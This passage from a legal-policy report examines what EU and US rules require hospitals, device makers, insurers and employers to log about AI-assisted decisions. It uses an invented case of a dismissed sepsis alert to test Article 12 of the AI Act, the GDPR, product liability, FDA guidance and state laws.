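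CEN and CENELEC (2025), the European standards bodies responsible, adopted an exceptional procedure to save time. If a draft gets a positive result at the comment stage, they can skip the final vote and hold the comments for the next version. If they use this procedure for prEN 18229-1, criticism of the draft may not affect the first version that makers follow.

The international draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), allows a fairly wide range of information in a log. An entry might have a timestamp, a source, an event code, a severity rating and the data itself. The draft's examples include a user override as an event and a screenshot as an entry. Makers that use timestamps must also justify their accuracy, which would help in a dispute over a few seconds.

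Much of that is optional, though, because the maker chooses which events to log based on risk. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German engineering association, says logs must mostly capture information about errors: codes, messages, severity, retries and recovery. They also include user IDs where privacy permits. Outsiders can have access only if they have permission and can guarantee that they will store the logs securely and delete them when no longer needed. A family's lawyer would presumably need a court order to count as having permission.

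The European draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, defines an event broadly enough to include an expected change that does not happen. An alert that nobody answers for half an hour could therefore be logged as an event. The draft defines traceability much more narrowly for the purposes of Article 12, as the ability to reconstruct from the automatic logs "a sufficient account of how the system was functioning". The account is sufficient if an authority or the maker can verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose.

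In the Munich case, a log could meet that definition by recording that the approved version ran on an adult inpatient at 03:12 and produced a valid score. The regulator would learn from it that the product worked as sold, but the family would learn nothing about the screen, the physician or the six seconds, on which their claim depends. The draft also covers events that help a deployer monitor the system, and a maker could log the dismissal under that heading. But makers have little reason to do so when the definition leaves out patients and courts.

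Another rule in the draft could help patients more. The maker must consider each hazardous situation it has identified, and if the harm could be irreversible, logs must be kept until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. Sepsis can kill or lead to amputation, so a sepsis model should fall under this rule, and six months would often be too short a time to keep its logs.

How much too short the period is depends on what "attribute" means. The hospital could identify the septic shock by 09:40 the same morning, but an expert might take two years to attribute it to a dismissed alert, and would need the log to do so. A maker who reads the rule narrowly could say that the treating doctors had all they needed within a week. A clear minimum, such as the national deadline for malpractice claims, would be easier to follow and harder to evade.

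### The argument that Article 12 covers the human side

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, takes a much broader view of the logging duty, arguing that logs of inputs, outputs, versions and errors don't satisfy Article 12 when people and AI work together on high-risk decisions. Many serious failures happen between the person and the system, when nobody is sure who is in charge, the human check is a formality, or a misunderstanding goes uncorrected. The paper calls the missing information the interaction-trace gap and proposes six kinds of record to fill it. The right-hand column applies them to the sepsis alert.

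| Proposed record | What it might contain for the 03:12 alert |
|---|---|
| Authority transitions | The nurse passes the alert to the physician at 03:14 |
| Declared and observed role of the system | The manual calls the score advisory, but staff rarely order sepsis tests without an alert |
| Oversight checkpoints | The physician opens the alert and dismisses it after six seconds |
| Repair episodes | A nurse corrects a mistyped blood pressure and the model recalculates |
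| Grounding signals (signs that the user understood the output) | The physician opens the lab results behind the score |
| Final decision ownership | The physician, by name |

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) found that AI agents' logs help developers reproduce a failure but often leave no equivalent record for the person affected. For example, a booking agent's log may contain the purchase but no evidence that the traveller saw the final fare or the cancellation terms.

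The paper's argument is harder to accept as a reading of Article 12, which concerns the system's "functioning". Legislators expressly required the names of the people checking the results only for biometric identification, so a court could reasonably infer that they did not want to require them elsewhere. Janssen doesn't think Article 12 requires richer records either, and regards Article 14 as the stronger basis because a bare log can't prove that effective oversight was possible. That seems right, but it makes the richer record a way to prove compliance rather than a duty in itself.

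The paper's contrast with current practice also now looks overstated. ISO/IEC 24970 already includes human oversight as a category of trigger and overrides as an example of an event, so a maker can log the dismissal without a new schema. Article 12 is about automatic recording, and other fields may be impossible to record that way. Software can detect that a physician opened the lab results, but someone has to judge later whether the physician understood them.

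The paper illustrates its schema with an invented hiring process and with *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 decision by a Canadian tribunal. Air Canada's chatbot told Moffatt, a customer, that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, and the airline then refused his claim. The tribunal found the airline liable without the records the schema would have produced. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, which an ordinary log would also contain. The schema might have helped Air Canada find out why its chatbot contradicted its policy.

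*Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company that set up logging to comply with Article 12 and found that its software recorded which client organisation was using the system, but not which person. Recording the person would have required rebuilding the login and logging systems, and might have conflicted with privacy. For the sepsis alert, the oversight checkpoint and the owner of the decision seem worth the extra work and privacy risk. The other four fields need a trial on real cases first, to see whether they help anyone resolve a dispute.

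### What a patient can get from the hospital

The cheapest way for a patient to get records in the EU is a request under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires neither a lawsuit nor a lawyer. Article 15 entitles people to a copy of their personal data, normally within a month. In *FT v DW* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that patients can have a first copy of their medical records free of charge without giving a reason, even if they want it for a lawsuit. A risk score of 0.81 is data about the patient, so the hospital should hand it over if it still has it.

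The court also considered access logs in *Pankki S* (2023), where a man who was both a customer and an employee of a Finnish bank wanted to know who had looked at his customer data. The court held that he could learn when and why the bank's staff had consulted it. He could learn their names only if he needed them to exercise his rights, and only if the staff's own rights were taken into account. By that reasoning, the Munich patient could find out that somebody opened their record at 03:20 but might not find out who.

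If the patient has died, the family can't use this route, because the GDPR covers only living people. National law may give them access instead. In Germany, heirs can inspect a patient's file to pursue a financial claim unless the patient would have objected. That file may not include the model's event log.

When a decision is fully automated, Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to meaningful information about the logic involved, as well as a copy of the data. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025), a mobile operator had refused a customer a contract at €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach that result. A formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is easy enough to understand. The court suggested that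 it might be enough to explain how far different data would have changed the result.

A company also can't refuse simply by calling its method a trade secret. It has to give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

This rule obviously applies to a lender who refuses a loan because of a credit score, but not so obviously to a physician who dismisses an alert, because the physician made that decision against the software's output. It might apply when the model misses a patient. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the court treated a credit score as an automated decision in its own right when the lender "draws strongly" on it. If a ward examines only the patients who trigger an alert, a low score effectively decides that a patient won't be examined. No court seems to have tested this argument in medicine. If it succeeded, the patient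 could ask which lab result would have triggered the alert, and the hospital could answer only if it or the maker had stored the inputs and could still run that version of the model.

Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation that applies even when the decision wasn't fully automated. A person can ask the deployer what role the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. For example, a rejected job applicant ranked 40th by the employer's software could use this right even if a manager made the final choice.

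The right to an explanation in Article 86 would not help the sepsis patient, because it covers the stand-alone systems in the Act's Annex III, and AI that is high-risk only because it is a medical device isn't among them. Annex III does list emergency triage systems, so a patient wrongly sorted by one could demand an explanation. The Omnibus postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, though not Article 86 itself, so it is doubtful that anybody can use the right before December 2027.

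### What a patient can get from the maker

The new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) gives injured people stronger rights against the maker. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, so the maker is strictly liable for injury caused by a defect. The directive covers products that go on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to adopt it into national law. A directive doesn't directly bind private companies, so a patient in a country that misses the deadline would have to sue under the older national rules.

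The directive would be of little help in a claim about the 03:12 alert, because the alert was correct. Suppose instead that the model gave another patient a score of 0.08, no alert appeared, and that patient went into septic shock. The patient would have to prove a defect, an injury and a causal link between them, all of which are hard for an outsider to establish.

Under Article 9, once the patient has presented enough to make the claim plausible, the court must order the maker to disclose the relevant evidence at its disposal, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets and require the maker to present the material in an understandable form. This duty to disclose is a considerable change in countries without US-style discovery.

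Article 10 then shifts some of the burden of proof. The court presumes that the product was defective if any of these applies:

- The maker fails to disclose evidence that the court ordered it to disclose.
- The product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction caused the injury during foreseeable use.

If the product is defective and the injury is typical of that defect, the court also presumes causation. If technical complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove even after disclosure, the patient need only show that it is likely. The maker can rebut any of these presumptions.

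A recital in the directive illustrates the second presumption with a product that lacks the means to log its operation as EU or national law requires. Once Article 12 applies to medical devices, in August 2028, a sepsis model without the required logging could be presumed defective for that reason alone. This may give manufacturers a stronger reason to log than the threat of a fine. It won't help with older models exempt from the Act.

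These rules have two weaknesses. First, a maker has to disclose only evidence it has, so if it deleted its logs on schedule after six months, the first presumption may not apply. It would also have lost its best means of rebutting the other presumptions, so a maker that trusts its product has a reason to keep its logs. Second, disclosure under Article 9 applies to the defendant, here the maker. If the model runs on the hospital's servers, the maker may have no log, and the patient would need national procedural law to get the hospital's copy.

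In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have let courts order deployers of high-risk systems, as well as makers, to disclose evidence. It withdrew the proposal in 2025. A claim against the Munich hospital for its physician's conduct therefore depends on German law, and EU law provides no presumption about missing logs.

Medical device law offers another way to get records, though it seems to get little attention. Under Article 10 of the Medical Device Regulation, an authority that believes a device has caused damage must, on request, help the potentially injured patient get the maker's documentation on the device's conformity. It can decline where the courts ordinarily handle such disclosure. The documentation would show how the maker tested the model, but probably not what the model did in the patient's case.

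### How long a hospital may keep the log

Most of these routes fail if the log no longer exists. The periods below differ so much that a hospital can comply with the first, then delete the log and defeat a claim under any of the others.

| Rule | Period |
|---|---|
| Minimum for logs under the AI Act | 6 months |
| Product liability claim | 3 years from when the patient knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and who was liable |
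| Final cut-off for that claim | Usually 10 years after the product went on the market, or 25 if the injury was slow to appear |
| Keeping a patient's chart in Germany | 10 years after treatment ends |
| Malpractice claim in Germany | 3 years from the end of the year in which the patient learned of the claim, and at most 30 years |

Under the GDPR's storage-limitation principle, the hospital may keep identifiable data only as long as it needs them for a stated purpose, so it can't simply keep everything for 30 years. The Omnibus restates that the AI Act leaves the GDPR unaffected, and the Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs applies unless data-protection law provides otherwise.

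How long the hospital can keep the sepsis log therefore depends on its purpose. If the hospital keeps it only to check that the software works, it will struggle to justify a second year. In *Digi* (2022), a Hungarian internet provider had copied customer data into a test database to fix a fault and left it there for nearly a year and a half, until a hacker found it. The Court of Justice held that keeping such a database for longer than the testing required breaches the storage limitation principle.

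A hospital that also keeps the log to deal with possible claims has a better argument. The GDPR recognises legal claims as a reason to refuse a request for deletion, and the limitation period gives the storage a definite end. But almost none of the patients in the log will sue, and a strict data-protection officer could call it excessive to keep millions of scores for the sake of a few lawsuits.

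An older judgment supports longer storage. In *Rijkeboer* (2009), a man asked the city of Rotterdam who had received his personal data over the previous two years. The city had deleted its records of recipients after one year, although it kept his basic data for much longer. The Court of Justice held that this did not strike a fair balance unless longer storage would be an excessive burden, because people can't exercise their rights over data if they can't find out what happened to it. The case predates the GDPR and concerned recipients of data, not AI. But a hospital that keeps a patient's chart for ten years and its records of the AI's part in that patient's care for six months is in a similar position. It would struggle to argue that longer storage costs too much, because a year of sepsis scores fits on a small disk.

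The sensible default is for the hospital to keep the score, the model version, what the screen displayed and the user's response for as long as it keeps the patient's chart. This includes scores that raised no alert, since they are the main evidence for a patient the model missed. The hospital should delete debugging data much sooner.

Staff have the most to lose from this, because a manager with a ten-year log of how many seconds each doctor spent on each alert would be tempted to rank the doctors. *When Agents Act Unwatched* recommends limiting what the records can be used for and who can see them, and providing a way to extract only the evidence needed for a dispute. For instance, after the first six months the hospital could encrypt the entries and let only its legal department open them, one patient at a time, when somebody makes a claim or requests access.

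## What FDA guidance asks makers to show, record and monitor

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical AI only if the software counts as a medical device, and it regulates makers far more than hospitals. If the invented case had happened in a US hospital, FDA policy would have affected what the maker had on file about its sepsis model, but it probably would not have required anyone to store the 03:12 alert.

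### Which software counts as a device

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed decision-support software that meets four criteria from the legal definition of a device. Software that fails even one of them stays under FDA regulation. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a nonbinding FDA guidance, explains how the agency interprets the criteria. FDA reissued it on 29 January to correct a version from about three weeks earlier.

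The table applies the criteria to the sepsis alert and to a hypothetical antibiotic adviser, which a physician uses on the morning round to choose a drug for a stable patient with a urinary infection.

| Criterion | Sepsis alert | Antibiotic adviser |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does not analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a measuring device | Doubtful, because it analyses repeated vital signs | Met: it uses symptoms, past hospital stays and past antibiotics |
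| 2. Displays or analyses medical information, such as test results or clinical guidelines | Doubtful, for the same reason | Met |
| 3. Supports a clinician's judgement without giving a specific output or directive | Failed: it warns of one condition | Met if it lists several drugs |
| 4. Lets the clinician independently review the basis of the recommendation | Failed: the decision is urgent | Met if it explains itself well enough |

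The doubt about the first two criteria comes from FDA's definition of a pattern. A single blood pressure reading is medical information, but a series of readings can be a pattern. One of FDA's examples of a device is software that analyses hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings for signs that a patient is getting worse. A model that rescores patients every 15 minutes could be similar, depending on how often new measurements arrive.

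The sepsis alert is a device in any case. Another of FDA's examples is software that detects a life-threatening condition "such as stroke or sepsis" and alerts a clinician. Such software fails the third and fourth criteria even if it uses only ordinary medical information.

FDA can treat otherwise identical software differently depending on how far ahead it predicts. FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against a tool that predicts future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same tool predicts problems in the next 24 hours, FDA will regulate it. By analogy, a model that estimated a patient's infection risk over the 90 days after surgery, to help plan follow-up visits, could well go unregulated.

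The 2026 revision removed time-critical use from FDA's reading of the third criterion, but Faruq and Deoras (2026) explained in an FDA webinar, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, that it still counts under the fourth, so the change may not open the way for sepsis alerts. The more important change is that FDA will now not enforce its requirements for software that offers only one recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The antibiotic adviser could therefore sometimes name a single drug.

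Observers differ on how deregulatory FDA's recent changes are. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the revision is not a fundamental deregulatory shift. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) calls the agency's recent approach "somewhat deregulatory". For sepsis alerts, Covington's view seems more accurate.

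### What the clinician should see, and whether anyone keeps it

To meet the fourth criterion, software must let clinicians rely mainly on their own judgement. FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state the intended users and patients, the required inputs and, in plain language, how the maker developed and tested the algorithm. The output should also give relevant facts about the individual patient, including any missing or unexpected data.

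For the antibiotic adviser, the facts about the patient matter most. A warning that the chart has no recent kidney test could change which drug or dose a physician chooses. FDA accepts "software or labeling", so most of the other information can go in a manual, though few physicians will open one on a ward round.

In the guidance, FDA does not ask the maker or the hospital to keep a record of what the software displayed. If the patient later suffered kidney damage and sued, the maker could use its manual and screen design to show that the software was supposed to warn about a missing kidney test, but not that the warning appeared that morning.

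The sepsis alert, by contrast, doesn't have to meet the fourth criterion, because that criterion is a condition for avoiding device regulation and the alert is a device anyway. FDA reasons that clinicians making urgent decisions are unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation, and that urgency increases automation bias. The physician's six seconds at 03:20 fit that description. FDA can still examine the alert's labelling and performance when it reviews the device.

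Makers of software that falls outside FDA's device rules don't have to keep the records those rules require. The antibiotic adviser might therefore give the physician a better explanation than the sepsis alert does, while its maker keeps fewer records of what goes wrong.

### What the maker of a regulated device has to record

According to the Congressional Research Service, FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, most of them as moderate-risk products substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Every device maker must run a quality system and report adverse events.

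The quality system includes a complaint file. A complaint is any communication, including an oral one, that alleges a deficiency in a device after its release. When a complaint calls for investigation, 21 CFR 820.35 requires the maker to record at least the device and its identifier, the date, the complainant, the details, any corrective action and any reply. If a nurse tells the maker that the sepsis alert fires all night for patients who are well, the maker has to evaluate the complaint. But the 03:12 alert was correct and nobody complained about it, so the file would have no entry for it.

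The adverse-event rules in 21 CFR Part 803 apply to hospitals as well as makers. A maker generally has 30 days to tell FDA that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report malfunctions that would be likely to do so if they happened again. A hospital has ten working days to report such a death to FDA and the maker, or such an injury to the maker.

"Contributed" includes user error and poor design. A hospital could therefore report the septic shock, arguing that a confusing display led the physician to dismiss a correct alert. I doubt many hospitals would read the rule that way, because a dismissal looks like clinical judgement. They would be more likely to report a case in which a patient went into shock after the model gave a score of 0.08.

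The hospital has to keep a file on each event it considers under these rules, including its reasons for reporting or not reporting. It must keep the file for at least two years from the event, so in the invented case it would have to keep the file for two more months when the family sued. The family could not use the report, because federal law keeps hospitals' device reports out of private lawsuits unless the person reporting knew the information was false. They could still ask for the underlying logs.

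A predetermined change control plan describes which changes a maker intends to make to its model and how it will test them. If FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new submission. For example, the sepsis model's maker might plan to retrain it every year and release the new version only if it catches at least as many cases on a fixed test set as the previous one. FDA published final guidance on such plans for AI devices in August 2025.

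The family's expert could learn from a plan what the maker was free to change, but not which version was running at 03:12. To work that out, the expert would need the maker's release records and the hospital's installation date. Some plans also allow different changes at different hospitals, which makes a stored version number more important.

FDA's broadest advice on AI devices still appears to be a draft. Bloomberg Law's *Drug, Medical Device Makers Get FDA Draft Guidance on AI Usage* (2025) reported its release in January 2025. The Congressional Research Service's June 2026 overview lists final guidance on change plans and cybersecurity, but no final version of this document. The draft covers a device's whole life, including how a maker might monitor performance after sale. A maker could follow that advice by compiling monthly accuracy figures for each hospital, without ever storing an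 alert alongside the physician's response.

FDA's clearest recommendation for automatic logging is about security. Its cybersecurity guidance, most recently issued in February 2026, recommends that devices log security events such as login attempts, configuration changes and unusual network traffic. It also recommends that makers document where the logs are stored and how they are archived or overwritten.

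If somebody had raised the alert threshold a week before the patient fell ill, such a log might show which account made the change and when, which would help the family in a claim against the hospital. But the log may not record the score of 0.81 or the dismissal, because neither is a security event.

### What Part 11 means by an audit trail

Software makers often advertise compliance with 21 CFR Part 11, FDA's regulation on electronic records and signatures. A hospital could easily take this to mean that the product keeps a record of every recommendation.

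Section 11.10(e) describes a secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trail that independently records when operators create, modify or delete electronic records. Changes to a record must not hide the earlier version. The organisation must keep the trail for at least as long as the record, and FDA can inspect and copy it.

Part 11 applies to electronic records that other FDA rules require or that companies submit to the agency, including electronic complaint files. If a maker's employee changed a complaint from "alert did not appear" to "user missed alert", the audit trail should preserve both versions. FDA said in 2003 that it would use discretion in enforcing the audit-trail requirement, but companies must still keep the underlying record.

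Part 11 does not ordinarily cover a patient's chart, because no FDA rule requires the hospital to keep it. Even when researchers take clinical-trial data from an EHR, FDA has said it does not intend to assess the EHR system against Part 11. An EHR audit log usually captures a physician looking at a score without entering anything. The regulation's audit trail omits this because the physician has not created, modified or deleted a record.

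### The August 2026 paper on generative AI

A language model is harder to test before sale than a sepsis score, because users can ask it almost anything and its answers vary. On 18 August 2026, FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, to collect opinions. The paper is not guidance, proposes no change in policy, and does not settle whether FDA has the legal power to do what it describes.

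Few generative AI devices are on the market. The Congressional Research Service wrote in June that FDA did not appear to have authorised any. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), from Innolitics, a consultancy for device makers, points to an UpDoc product that FDA cleared in December 2025. That product uses a language model for conversation and fixed rules for medical decisions, so the disagreement may be about what counts as a generative device.

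FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device is sold in exchange for more monitoring afterwards. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists the monitoring options as periodic retesting, checks for declining performance, and clinicians' review of a sample of outputs.

Random sampling is good at finding common errors but often misses rare ones. Suppose clinicians review 300 randomly chosen outputs a month. If 1% of outputs contain a dangerous error, there is a 95% chance that their sample will include at least one. If the rate is 0.1%, the chance falls to 26%.

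Sampling requires someone to store the real inputs and outputs until reviewers choose which ones to check. That would be a useful start on a per-decision record, but the maker could then delete everything the reviewers didn't choose. In the invented case, reviewers who saw only inputs and outputs would also miss the problem, because they would mark the 03:12 alert as correct and learn nothing about the physician who dismissed it.

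#### When another company changes the model

Many medical products will run on a general-purpose model from another company. If that company updates its model, the product's answers can change even if the device maker changes nothing. FDA asks how device makers should detect and assess such updates. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) mentions contracts and technical controls as possible mechanisms.

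Innolitics favours rerunning a performance test every night. This could catch a large change within a day, but the maker would still not know which version produced each answer since the last test. A small change might also be hard to tell from the model's normal variation. A contract that fixed the model version and required notice of updates would help more in a dispute, provided the product stored the version with each answer.

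The paper also proposes voluntary master files, in which a model's developer gives FDA confidential information that device makers can refer to in their own applications. A footnote lists possible contents, including training-data sources, known failures in health care, commitments to give notice of updates, and "audit log availability".

That last item is easy to overrate. If a developer stated that its service keeps logs for 30 days, FDA would know that the logs existed, but the file would not contain them. Neither the hospital nor the patient would be entitled to read the file. Developers could also decline to submit one, and FDA acknowledges that they have "limited incentive to disclose".

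#### What the comments asked for

The comment period closed on 19 October with more than 500 responses, according to *GenAI* from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reported that groups representing clinicians and hospitals want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices. The groups argue that makers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools.

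That argument is reasonable for testing the model but weaker for monitoring, because the hospital has most of the evidence about what clinicians did with the output and what happened to the patient. A maker that had to monitor its product in use would need hospitals to collect and share this information.

Business groups worry more about the burden of regulation. FDA's paper proposes assessing risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports considering both, but asks for objective criteria and opposes using the result as an unofficial device classification. The Chamber also wants FDA to test specific tasks and avoid claims of general "competency".

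The Chamber argues that FDA should consider whether a person reviews the output before any clinical action, and that person's qualifications. If FDA lowers a product's risk rating because of a reviewer, it should ask for evidence that the review happens. The obvious evidence would be logs of how long reviewers spent and how often they changed the output.

Innolitics strongly supports shifting effort from testing before sale to monitoring afterwards. It argues that a premarket study tests one fixed version of a device, while monitoring catches failures nobody predicted. It adds that makers would pay for monitoring once they had revenue. The drawback is that patients would face more of the uncertainty in the meantime. Innolitics sells services to device makers, so it has an interest in the outcome.

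Covington warns that formal policy could take months or years. FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, and the main guidance followed years later.

### Federal certification of health-records software

The federal health department also sets standards for EHR software through a certification programme. Certification is voluntary for makers, but Medicare's payment rules give hospitals a strong reason to buy certified products.

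A 2024 rule, HTI-1, added requirements for decision support that took effect in January 2025. Certified software must let users see "source attributes", facts about how a tool works. There are 31 for predictive models, including the intended use, input data, validation results and update schedule. The family's expert could learn from them how the maker had tested the sepsis model, but nothing about the 03:12 alert.

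The same rule comes much closer to a per-decision record for simpler alerts based on clinical guidelines. The software must let users give feedback on these alerts, and must be able to export the alert, the action taken, any comment, the user, the date and the location. This requirement does not cover predictive models, so a drug-allergy warning could come with a better record of the physician's response than a sepsis score does, although the sepsis score is harder to check. The rule requires the software to have this feature but does not require hospitals to use it.

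In December 2025 the department proposed removing the source attributes in HTI-5, a deregulatory rule that calls them "model card" requirements. A hospital should check whether the repeal is final before relying on them. It can also write the same list into its purchase contracts, which a repeal would not affect.

### Whether a hospital has to log each recommendation

FDA has no general rule requiring hospitals to log each AI recommendation. A hospital that uses a sepsis model as sold must keep files on reportable events, but it can do that without storing every alert. HIPAA's audit rule probably doesn't require storing every alert either.

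There are exceptions. A clinician who tests an unapproved, significant-risk device in a trial must record each patient's exposure to it, which for an AI system could mean recording individual outputs. A hospital that develops its own model may take on some of a maker's duties, particularly if it supplies the model to other hospitals. FDA can also attach conditions to a particular type of device.

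The general position could change. The discussion paper asks how to divide monitoring among makers, clinicians and institutions, and Congress has told FDA to report which new powers, if any, it needs to oversee AI devices after deployment. For now, apart from any state law, a duty to store the 03:12 score would most likely come from the hospital's contract with the maker, and the hospital would have to negotiate for it.

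## What US state laws require to be recorded

None of the main state laws on AI decisions clearly requires the hospital to store the 03:12 alert. Colorado's new law comes closest to requiring a per-decision record, but it exempts most of health care.

Only some of these laws explicitly require records. California, for example, requires employers to keep the inputs and outputs of their hiring software. Others require a notice, a human reviewer or an assessment of the whole system. A company subject to one of these other laws will usually want records to prove it complied, but it can choose which to keep and may prefer not to create evidence against itself.

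### Health coverage

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, covers software that health insurers use to decide whether care is medically necessary. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. The reviewer must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances.

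Suppose the sepsis patient survives, the insurer's software recommends refusing a fourth week of rehabilitation, and the insurer's physician agrees. Before SB 1120, California law already required the insurer to give its clinical reasons in writing and to tell the treating doctor who was responsible for the refusal. SB 1120 also requires the insurer to describe its use of the software in written policies and to let state regulators inspect the tool. It does not require the insurer to store what the software recommended for this patient or how long the physician spent on the file. The letter could be identical whether the physician read 200 pages or only clicked "agree", and several lawsuits over algorithmic denials centre on which of these happened.

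Other states have passed similar laws. Since July 2026, Arizona has required an insurer's medical director to review each medical-necessity denial personally and use independent judgement. Maryland requires insurers to report every quarter whether AI was used in their adverse decisions, so they have to record at least that.

Texas goes further in SB 815, a 2025 law that bars an automated system from making an adverse determination even in part. The state's insurance commissioner can audit a reviewer's use of such a system at any time. But an insurer that stores the software's recommendation next to the physician's denial creates evidence that the software played a part, so the ban may discourage insurers from keeping the record that would best test whether they obey it.

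These laws apply only to state-regulated insurers. Most Americans with coverage through a job are in plans where the employer pays the medical bills itself, and federal benefits law largely exempts those plans from state insurance rules.

The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, through which state insurance regulators coordinate, adopted a model bulletin on AI in December 2023, and about half the states have issued a version of it. Regulators that issue it expect insurers to have a written programme for governing AI and to consider whether their models' results are traceable and reproducible. The bulletin also lists documents that an examiner may request. But it only explains how regulators interpret existing law, and it doesn't specify what to record about each decision.

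### Clinical care

Texas's SB 1188, most of which took effect in September 2025, lets clinicians use AI to suggest a diagnosis or treatment if they review all records created with it. The review must follow the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records, and clinicians must disclose their use of AI to patients. The state attorney general can seek penalties from $5,000 for a negligent violation to $250,000 for a knowing one committed for financial gain.

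The law requires a review but does not require a record of it. A bare score of 0.81 also may not count as a record created with AI, since that phrase better describes a drafted note. If it does count, the physician in the hypothetical case might have complied by looking at the alert for six seconds, because the statute sets no minimum review time. The hospital's evidence of the review would be the EHR audit log, which it keeps for other reasons.

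When an AI drafts a clinical note, Texas's SB 1188 doesn't require anyone to keep the draft. Texas hospitals must generally keep a patient's chart for ten years after the last treatment, so the signed note will survive. But without the draft, a later reader can't tell whether the clinician corrected errors in it or signed it unread.

California's AB 3030 gives clinics a stronger practical reason to log reviews. It requires a disclaimer on messages to patients about their clinical information if generative AI wrote them, unless a licensed clinician has read and reviewed them. A clinic that omits the disclaimer needs to be able to prove who reviewed each message.

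### Hiring

California's civil-rights regulations, in force since October 2025, contain the clearest duty to keep records. They cover any computational process that makes an employment decision or helps a person make one. Employers must keep applications, selection criteria and "automated-decision system data" for four years. That data includes the data used in the system, its results, and the data used to customise it for the employer.

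The Colorado rules discussed below give the example of an employer whose software picks 10 of 87 applicants for interview. In California, that employer would have to keep the inputs and results for all 87. The records of the 77 rejected applicants matter most, because an applicant who suspects age discrimination needs to compare their score with those of younger people.

The retention period also fits the deadlines for complaints. An applicant generally has three years to complain to California's Civil Rights Department, and a year to sue after the department issues a right-to-sue notice. Once someone complains, the employer has to keep the relevant records until the case ends. The regulations don't give applicants a right to see the data, so applicants would usually get it through the department's investigation or in discovery.

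Even this duty doesn't produce a full record of each decision. If the software ranks an applicant 40th and a recruiter rejects them, the employer must keep the rank, but no rule requires it to record whether the recruiter opened the application. If the software's maker holds much of the data, the employer also needs a contract that guarantees access to it for four years.

Illinois's HB 3773, in force since January 2026, requires employers to tell applicants and employees when they use AI in decisions such as hiring, promotion and dismissal. It also bars them from using AI in a way that has a discriminatory effect, or using zip codes as a stand-in for race or another protected characteristic. The statute does not require employers to store the AI's output, although an employer accused of a discriminatory effect would struggle to defend itself without the results for the whole applicant pool.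 New York City's hiring law requires an annual bias audit of the tool but no file on each applicant.

Federal rules require employers to keep hiring records for one year, but people in Illinois have two years to file a discrimination complaint. An employer that followed only the federal rule could therefore delete the rankings halfway through the complaint period. Illinois's Department of Human Rights enforces the law and can issue rules that add detail. People can take their claims to court after going through the department.

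### Consumer decisions in California

Rules for other important decisions take effect in California and Colorado on 1 January 2027. California's rules are regulations under the state's privacy act, which covers only certain businesses, so many automated systems may fall outside them (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). The regulations apply to decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and health care, though the act exempts most medical data that health-privacy laws already protect.

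The regulations cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They don't apply if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A lender is therefore covered if its staff click "confirm" on every refusal, but not if they examine each application in this way. A lender that relies on such examinations would be wise to log them, but the regulations don't specify what the log should contain.

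Under California's rules, a covered company must notify people before it uses the technology, let them opt out in many cases, and explain on request how the system's logic and output led to the decision about them. It would struggle to answer such a request without a stored output, but the explicit retention periods apply to other documents. The company must keep records of consumers' requests for 24 months, and its risk assessment of the processing for five years or as long as the processing continues, whichever is longer. The California Privacy Protection Agency and the attorney general enforce these rules, and consumers can't sue over violations.

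### Colorado's replacement for its AI Act

Colorado's original AI Act, signed in May 2024, never took effect. It would have required companies to assess high-risk systems every year and take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Legislators postponed its start date from February to June 2026, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, and then replaced the act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) describes the new law, signed on 14 May, as a framework built on transparency, documentation and consumer rights.

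Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies when the output of an automated system "materially influences" a decision about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential government services. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome. The law does not cover a tool that only summarises documents for a human reader.

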